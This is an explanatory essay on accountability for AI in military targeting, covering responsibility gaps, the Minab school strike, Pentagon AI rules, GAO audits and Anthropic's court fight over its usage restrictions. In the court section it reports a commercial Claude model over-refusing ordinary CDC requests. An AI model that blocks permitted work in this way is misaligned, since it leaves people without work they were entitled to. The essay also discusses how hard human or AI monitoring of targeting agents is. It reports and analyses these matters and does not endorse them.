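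Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), considering who could be blamed when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally be called a war crime. He examined three candidates. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong target, and the more autonomous it is, the less they determine its choices. The commanding officer accepted a risk, but Sparrow thought it unfair to hold officers responsible for choices they could not control. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow held that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

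He wanted to keep such weapons out of war because no one would be responsible when a robot killed civilians. He did not think this excused the armies that used them.

### Blaming the decision to deploy

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that technology does not by itself create a gap in responsibility, and that any gap exists because an institution chose it or was negligent. He compares the commander to a ship's captain who loses her command after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep in her cabin, because authority over the ship includes responsibility for how it runs without her. In the same way, a commander who authorises a system to strike certain kinds of target within set limits is still responsible for the work delegated to it.

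This works better for accountability than for punishment. A navy can remove a captain without proving that she knew about the danger, but a war crimes court can't convict her without that proof. The comparison also assumes that one person is in charge. In the hypothetical strike, a procurement office bought the agent, a headquarters set the pace and somebody decided that nobody needed to check old records. The captain's decision to press the button mattered less than any of these. Filler describes this danger, with senior leaders pleading ignorance while the people below them take the blame.

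He also points out that avoiding AI can be wrong. If a well-tested system would kill fewer civilians than a tired human staff, a commander who refuses it accepts avoidable deaths. That seems right, but it depends on evidence that the system is better in the conditions where the commander would use it.

### Can recklessness cover an unpredictable system?

A person is reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it anyway. If recklessness is enough for a war crime, a commander who deploys an AI agent with known faults can't escape liability by saying that nobody intended the result.

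It remains disputed whether recklessness is enough to make someone guilty of a war crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in its *Galić* judgment on the siege of Sarajevo, while the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge by default. The question came up again after a US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people in 2015. *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) questions the widely supported claim that customary law accepts recklessness. Opinio Juris' *The Attack on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz* (2020) goes further, arguing that recklessness should not count in targeting decisions at all, partly because necessity works differently in targeting than in ordinary criminal law.

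Even if recklessness counts, it is hard to apply when nobody can predict which of an agent's recommendations will be wrong. Suppose a command knows from tests that 2% of the recommendations are civilian buildings, and it approves 1,000 recommendations without checking them. It should expect about 20 unlawful targets. If the errors are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is about two in a billion (0.98^1000). But a prosecutor has to charge someone over a particular attack, and the risk for any single building was only 2%. The commander can argue that 2% isn't substantial, or that human analysts do no better. It would be strange if dividing near-certain deaths into 1,000 small risks made the policy acceptable, but the existing crimes fit individual attacks much better than policies.

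Of the two agents in the airline example, the erratic one may leave a commander better protected against a criminal charge. If tests show that the steady agent always fails on sites that have changed use, a commander who lets it handle those sites knows that the risk there is high. A commander who uses the erratic agent knows only the average risk.

Filler argues that commanders must be able to reasonably foresee a weapon's effects, so they cannot lawfully use a system in a setting where they can't reliably understand it. The decision to field the erratic agent would then be the breach. But the law sets no numerical threshold for predictability, and a command can usually point to some test that its system passed.

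### Do machine logs make tracing easier?

People make decisions in war under stress and often can't explain them afterwards. Filler argues that software can do better because it can record what information it used and which options it rejected. He also insists that tracing a decision is different from holding someone accountable for it.

In the invented strike, the log would help a lot because it would record both database entries, the merge and the eight seconds. But it wouldn't necessarily show why the language model kept the military label. An agent can write an explanation, but that is also model output and may not describe what caused the choice. This gap is less of a problem for most inquiries, since the army's fault would be acting on a six-year-old entry without checking it, whatever happened inside the model.

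The more serious weakness is that the army owns the log. A detailed record that the public, the courts and the victims can't see may help the army fix its system without helping anyone else hold the army accountable.

### What is left of the officer's approval

Sparrow wrote about weapons that choose their own targets. In the invented strike a person approved the target. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on language models leave such approval with hardly any content. (The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.)

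In Davidovic's account, older targeting software follows rules that programmers set in advance about which sensor to trust and when to ask a person, while an agent makes those choices as it goes. If radar measures a vehicle's speed as 45 mph and a camera measures it as 38, the agent works out whether they have detected one vehicle or two. It can send a drone for another look, or accept lower confidence because of something in its memory. It also breaks the commander's order into smaller goals and reorders them when the situation changes. Programmers can still write a rule about when to consult a human, but a language model interprets it. She describes this as moving initiative and interpretation from people to the machine.

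Davidovic then proposes that human judgment must, at a minimum, be among the main things we would mention if someone asked why the missile hit this target and what justified the strike. An army usually strikes one building and not another because of how data was merged and interpreted. If an AI agent did that work, the officer's approval explains very little. She concludes that such agents can't meet the demand for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the current UN negotiating text on autonomous weapons.

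Davidovic argues that the judgment people exercised when they designed and tested the agent is too remote to explain a particular death, especially if the agent has since changed its plan or its memory. She also thinks the agent processes too much for people to monitor in real time, so the monitor would have to be another AI system, which would need monitoring too. She acknowledges that it's unclear how far armed forces have got with agents of this kind.

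Her argument is slightly too broad, because an officer who approves a target on the word of ten human analysts can't retrace their reasoning either. But an inquiry can question the analysts, and the army can discipline them. Replacing them with an AI agent therefore removes people who could have been held accountable, even if the officer understands no less than before.

A person's approval can also be a meaningful check even if nobody follows the agent's reasoning, because checking a result is often much easier than reconstructing how a system reached it. With a recent photograph of the building, a list of every record near those coordinates, and a few minutes to look at them, the captain could have found the clinic.

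Whether officers would look depends partly on psychology. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to alert students to an event, they missed it more often than students working without the aid. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations even though accurate instruments contradicted them. But Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it outperformed a human forecaster.

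These studies predate language-model agents, and they tested students in a laboratory rather than officers advised by lawyers. Together they suggest that trust depends heavily on whether people see the errors. This is a problem for targeting, because an officer may never learn that a building was a clinic. The flight aid didn't act on its own or interpret anything, so approval can become a formality even with much simpler software than Davidovic has in mind.

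### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of AI's part is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg reconstruction published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. When it appeared on 21 September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility and the Pentagon had not released the investigation's report, so the findings about AI are known only through those officials.

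The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, and the site kept its military label.

It went into Maven Smart System with that label and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven, software from the company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. It helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. It isn't clear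 why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for finding flaws in the intelligence and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Other accounts put the blame elsewhere. The headline of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* states its sources' view. The article also describes Anthropic's Claude as one of the models that feed data into Maven, but that doesn't show that Claude had anything to do with this target. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, some staff had the alerts that others were supposedly waiting for. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’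 led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.

Most of these accounts are compatible. People left a wrong label in a database, software passed it on quickly, and staff who might have caught the error assumed the software would. This resembles the flight experiment, in which people stopped looking for problems the aid hadn't flagged. The case supports the worry about empty approval but isn't evidence for Davidovic's explanation, since nobody has shown that an agent took the initiative or interpreted anything.

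Human reviewers could have made the missing check. If comparing a target with recent images takes half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or a ten-hour day for 50 people. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. According to the officials, no member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence. This suggests that an automatic check was also feasible, though it may not have been ready in February.

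In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that the US was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission said the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas Pentagon officials described an outdated label. It is hard to say which account is right without the American records, and the mission noted that the US had not answered its requests for information.

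Some lawyers who don't defend the war think the mission's reasoning falls short. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) expresses no doubt that the US committed war crimes in Iran, but finds the mission's analysis unpersuasive. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, also thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that the finding attributes awareness of the risk to "the United States", whereas a criminal court needs a person who was aware of it. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 didn't order the strike, and those who approved it may never have seen the note. CNN's report of ignored warnings matters because it could connect the knowledge to particular officials.

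The International Criminal Court is not currently an option because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, as the law professor Heidi Matthews explains in an interview with the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, *AI is shortening the “kill chain” in Iran war*. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, considers Article 92 of the US military code more realistic. In a passage reproduced in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), he argues that a prosecutor would have to prove only that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, not that the person intended to hit a school.

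But Article 92 leaves the decision to prosecute with the armed forces, and the admiral who ordered the investigation heads the command that carried out the strike. The article would also be easier to use against staff who failed to recheck the site than against the people who removed the reviewers. Review by a civilian-harm team had become routine but was never mandatory, so skipping it broke no clear duty. Hegseth, as a civilian, isn't subject to the military code.

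## Does the Pentagon follow its own rules for AI?

The law of war sets no minimum amount of testing for a weapon and no minimum time for checking a target, so a lot depends on the rules that armed forces write for themselves. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has several for AI. In 2020 it became the first military in the world to adopt ethical principles for AI, according to *Responsible AI*, a web page of its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). The department can rewrite or waive its rules without a vote in Congress.

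### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The oldest of the rules is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive that the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Like all the department's directives, it binds the whole department. It requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

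That doesn't require a human to approve every attack, though many people think it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explained that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version keeps the key sentence. Suppose the navy wants a drone boat that patrols an area and sinks any vessel matching a list of enemy types. An officer who chooses the area, the hours and the list has exercised some judgment over the use of force, even if nobody looks at a vessel before the boat sinks it.

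It is unclear whether that is enough judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the new version missed a chance to clear up the old one's ambiguities, and the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic noted that neither version explains what level is "appropriate". The wording is vague because no single level would suit every case. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles has to fire within seconds, while a planned strike on a building can wait for a second opinion. But the department could have set a level for each kind of weapon, and without one it is hard for an inquiry to find that an officer had too little control.

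The Department of Defense's directive is firmer about testing. It says a weapon must have demonstrated its performance and reliability "under realistic conditions", and the people who authorise or operate it must follow the law of war.

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review, in which top officials approve the weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. The drone boat would need one. Weapons are exempt if a person still selects the targets, as are supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming attacks. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review, and the Harvard clinic quotes the condition for a waiver as "urgent military need".

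In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. Four years later the publication still couldn't establish whether any had. Outsiders can't tell whether no project had combined enough autonomy with lethal force, officials had granted waivers, or project offices had avoided the review, which they can do by formally assigning a person to select targets, however little that person does.

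The 2023 text still appears to be in force, as there is no public sign of a 2026 revision. In July, Tan (2026) was still arguing for an update to the text's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

### Software that only recommends

The directive covers weapons but exempts cyber weapons, and it does little to regulate decision-support systems. If the US Army had bought the agent in the invented clinic strike, the directive would not have required a senior review, because a captain formally selected every target, however quickly. Maven, which put the school in Minab on a list of recommended targets, also leaves the formal decision to people.

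In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes a future shift from today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that involve AI but doesn't contain any.

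A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well accurately describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it, and a statement to a journalist doesn't bind future commanders. The doctrine isn't public, so people outside the department can't easily compare it with the official's statement.

### The six tenets

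In 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks issued a memo with six tenets for what the department calls Responsible AI. The tenets apply to AI in general, including software that isn't part of a weapon.

| Tenet | What it asks of the department |
| --- | --- |
| Governance | Set up oversight within each component (a military service or agency) and across the department |
| Warfighter trust | Train users, test systems and monitor them in real time |
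| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Manage risks from purchase through to use |
| Requirements validation | Write responsible AI into the formal requirements for a system |
| Ecosystem | Work with allies, companies and universities, and promote shared norms |
| Workforce | Recruit, train and keep staff who can do all this |

Hicks also created a Responsible AI Working Council and told it to draft a strategy for putting the tenets into practice, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The department published that strategy in 2022.

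The tenets have little legal weight. Alissa Czyz, who directed a congressional review of them, told NPR that "it's a memo", not a department instruction, though the department had signalled that people should implement it (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Directive 3000.09 gives the tenets some force for weapons, because it requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the ethical principles and the 2022 strategy. For a planning tool that the directive doesn't cover, the tenets rest only on the memo.

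### An "AI-first" force

In a strategy memo dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department of War to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language "into any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

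Developers often forbid certain uses of their models in published policies. A supplier that accepts the new contract language gives up those restrictions for its military customer (Anthropic's refusal started a dispute with the department). The remaining limits are the law and the department's own policies. But the contract language refers only to lawful use, so the supplier has no contractual ground to object if the department drops one of its policies.

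Several of the memo's other orders make the department's policies easier to drop or harder to follow. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, which could include parts of Directive 3000.09, although the memo doesn't mention the directive. Hegseth also wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Test results for one model are weak evidence about its successor, so the department would have to test each new model, with very little time to do it.

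The memo also requires monthly reports on how fast projects deploy AI, and measures of how much people use it and how it affects missions. Its unclassified text doesn't require measuring error rates or civilian harm. Each of the memo's seven leading projects has a "single accountable leader" who must show progress to the Deputy Secretary every month. This is accountability in Bovens's sense, but the leaders mostly have to answer questions about speed.

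Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" among the "blockers" that the strategy aims to remove, but the memo's wording is narrower. The section with "responsible AI" in its title concerns ideological "tuning" and suppliers' usage policies, and it doesn't repeal the tenets. However, the memo orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it, so it probably overrides the tenets wherever the two conflict.

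Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argues that the department has historically used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's analysis for the National Defense University. These arguments have some merit. If approval takes two years, a model will be long out of date by the time it is approved, and a rival with newer tools may win battles because of it. Richard and colleagues also accept that some faults appear only in use.

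But the memo gives no estimate of either risk, and it applies the same rule to very different jobs. One of its projects gives chatbots to three million staff, who can correct a bad draft before sending it. Another covers agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where a mistake can kill people before anyone notices. Learning from use also depends on somebody recording failures, but congressional auditors found that some project officials didn't know whether anyone would.

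### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the department carries out its commitments on responsible AI. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February. GAO surveyed officials about ten of them, including tools for recognising targets and AI agents. The NPR report gives their answers:

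- Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the requirements for their system were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

These numbers can't support claims about the whole department. GAO didn't choose the ten projects at random, and even if it had, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The officials were also describing their own projects, which gave them a reason to be generous.

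The answer about risks is also ambiguous. A team that tests its system properly will find risks, so the four officials who didn't report any may be the bigger worry. A project may be monitored in the future even if the official doesn't know about it, although a team that took the tenets seriously would have planned for it. The answer about requirements is the clearest sign of a problem, because four officials said outright that their projects fell short.

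GAO's figures on the Pentagon's AI oversight are better evidence because they don't come from a sample. Of the 64 efforts listed in the 2022 strategy, 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it had no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they should meet. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

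GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage, and the department agreed to both. It had done neither by 22 October, which proves little because the report had come out only eight days earlier. But CDAO officials had already told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. GAO can't force the department to follow its recommendations. It asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two earlier ones, about who is responsible for which AI work and about identifying the department's AI staff.

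The auditors also reject Hegseth's view that caution and speed are opposed. They argue that soldiers will adopt AI sooner if they have reason to trust it. That is plausible, but the findings on staffing and meetings don't show whether it is true.

Hegseth also cut nearly 100 civilian posts in 2025 from the office that oversees the testing of weapons before troops receive them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The directive still requires tests under realistic conditions. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams before the Minab strike. In both cases, the policy formally remained after most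 of the people who carried it out had gone.

### A requirement with a deadline

In October the department also showed that it can write an enforceable rule about how models behave. MeriTalk describes new contract language that implements President Trump's executive order against "woke AI" by requiring language models to follow two "unbiased AI" principles. "Truth-seeking" means putting factual accuracy first and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards an ideology.

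An analyst who gets an answer that seems to break one of these principles can report it, and the department can send the supplier a written notice. The supplier has 15 business days to respond. If it then fails to take the required corrective action, it has broken a material term of its contract, which gives the department grounds to act against it. The department may also ask how the supplier trained and tested the model.

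The principles are about as vague as the tenets, and people will disagree about what counts as neutral. An erratic model makes disputes harder to settle, because a supplier that repeats the analyst's question may get a good answer. Officials can also adapt the clauses to the risk and complexity of a purchase. Even so, the clauses require somebody to answer by a certain date, which the tenets never did. Read literally, "truth-seeking" could even cover a model that gives confident but wrong answers about a building, though the clauses mainly address ideology.

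Binding a supplier is easier than binding oneself, and the White House required these clauses anyway. But the department has also recently set rules for its own staff. An instruction that took effect on 8 September requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, and requires teams to record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Nothing comparable is public for AI-recommended targets, where a record of the model and a real human check would be at least as useful.

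### Can anyone enforce the department's rules?

The four tests for accountability give quite different results for the directive, the tenets and the new contract clauses.

| Test | Directive 3000.09 | Responsible AI tenets | "Unbiased AI" clauses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone discover a breach? | Insiders can; the public rarely learns of reviews or waivers | Auditors can, if officials answer candidly | Users can report an output |
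| Can they trace it to a person or body? | Senior officials approve or waive | Often unclear who is responsible | The supplier |
| Is there a standard? | Testing and review, but no definition of "appropriate" judgment | Six broad aims | Two broad principles, written into a contract |
| Can someone impose a sanction? | The department, on its own people | Nobody in particular | The department, on the supplier |

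The directive is strongest on tracing responsibility, because a senior official has to sign an approval. An inquiry into the drone boat could ask that official what tests they had seen. Tracing responsibility is much harder under the tenets. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the department often lacks clarity about "who is responsible for what", and GAO's earlier recommendation on the same point is still open.

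Even weak rules are of some use to outsiders. Without the tenets, GAO would have had no standard by which to report that four projects fell short. In September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that agencies had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. A written promise makes such a complaint harder to dismiss. But neither auditors nor individual senators can punish a breach, and the department can remove the standard they rely on. Bills in Congress would prevent it from removing some of these rules by making them law.

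Senior review of autonomous weapons may soon matter more. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later the leaders of the effort set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command wants weapons that choose and attack their own targets, senior officials will have to review many of them, or the Deputy Secretary will have to waive the review. The directive doesn't require the department to tell the public whether it reviewed the weapons or waived the review.

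## Can a supplier stop a military from using its model in a given way?

The Department of War can waive most of its own rules for AI, so a developer that objects to a particular use can't rely on them. The developer can write a usage policy (a list of forbidden uses) into the contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how customers use it, or stop supplying it. These measures work reasonably well when the developer runs the model and customers use it over the internet, but they are much less effective when a military runs its own copy on a closed network.

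### What the developer still controls

The clearest public account comes from a lawsuit between the department and Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security customers. Its description relies largely on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, which the government did not rebut.

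| Measure | On the developer's own service | On a closed military network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usage policy | The developer can notice a breach and ban the user | The contract still binds the customer, but the developer can't see a breach |
| Trained refusals | The model may decline a request | The refusals stay in the delivered copy, and the military can test for them before accepting it |
| Live monitoring | Software can detect harmful activity and sometimes block it | Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't block anything |
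| Withdrawal | The developer can cut off access at once | The developer can withhold the next model but can't shut down the delivered copy |

The department's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't view the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy, so it would learn of a violation only if somebody reported it.

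Trained refusals work without anyone monitoring the model, but they can depend only on the request and any context supplied with it. A request to find the vehicles in a drone photograph looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or straight to a missile. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless for a lot of permitted work, but if it accepts them, it can end up as part of an autonomous weapon.

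Models sometimes refuse too much and sometimes too little. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that leading models rarely refused when the testing company Vals asked them to identify targets in simulated battlefields.

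### From a contract clause to a blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the department. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody in the department described the usage policy as a security risk during this time.

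In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for staff, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". (Hegseth's January 2026 memo demanded something similar from every AI supplier.) Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusals in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". He also said Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

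On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts its government contracting. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he could use to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That second threat implied that Claude was indispensable, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a danger to national security.

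Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

The war on Iran began the following day. The armed forces kept using Claude, mainly through Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic couldn't have ended this use quickly. Trump had also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

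### Two designations and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March the company challenged each designation in a different court. Both sides can claim to have won, so the order of events since then matters.

- **26 March:** Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked one designation and the orders of 27 February while the case continued. She did not require the department to use Claude, as CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk* reported. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold.
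- **8 April:** The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation. Other agencies could therefore use Claude, while defence contractors couldn't use it in their work for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk.
- **27 August:** Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and made the block permanent.
- **25 September:** The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
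- **13 October:** Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

Michael nevertheless insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was correct, because the California case covered only one of the two designations and the other has remained in force.

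In *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the rehearing on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided whether to grant it. Full-court rehearings are rare, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects one here because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

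The status of the August ruling is less clear. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal. After the D.C. decision, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case.

### Why the courts disagreed

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently, which explains a good part of the disagreement but not all of it.

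| Question | California (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | D.C. Circuit (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
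| Did Anthropic get a fair procedure? | No, it had no notice and no chance to object beforehand | The department skipped required steps, but this made no difference to the result |

The definitions matter because the government made concessions about the risk Claude posed. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the summer the government no longer claimed that the company could do this to a delivered copy, and it accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government was left with only a lack of "trust", which was based mainly on Anthropic's public criticism.

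The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could by itself limit military operations, even if the company can't access or change the model afterwards, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on an agency's experience of Claude refusing researchers' questions and on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation.

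Neither the refusals at the CDC nor the complaint about an operation is strong evidence about Claude Gov. In the California record, the refusals came from the commercial version. The complaint rested on a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software vendor. The record didn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

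The court's reading of the law could cover almost any developer, because all of them decide what their models learn to refuse. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a supply-chain risk. The court might treat that company differently. Anthropic argues much the same point in its petition, saying that a law aimed at hostile foreigners now presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

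The disagreement over retaliation is about facts. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing a company for criticising it. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, the government had to prove it would have done the same without that speech. The government pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and suffered no penalty until he refused the contract term. Lin answered that the restrictions had also existed for two years without trouble, and that talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the dispute became public.

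Michael's memo supports her view, since it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. It also lists the refused terms, so the D.C. majority's explanation has some basis. But given the memo's reference to the press, it is hard to see how the majority found no causal connection at all. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which suggests that the department didn't seriously expect sabotage.

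In the due process ruling, Lin found that the department had misunderstood the technology and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had shown it the memo. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of a prior hearing partly because the Iran war had begun within days. Urgency is a good reason to replace a supplier quickly, but it less clearly justifies skipping an exchange of letters while the military continues to use the product.

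### What neither court decided

No judge has ruled on whether the refused uses are lawful or whether Claude could do them safely. Lin accepted that Amodei's warnings were protected speech, but they would be protected even if he were wrong. The D.C. majority asked whether Hegseth's judgement about the supplier was reasonable, and didn't need to decide whether he should use AI in autonomous weapons.

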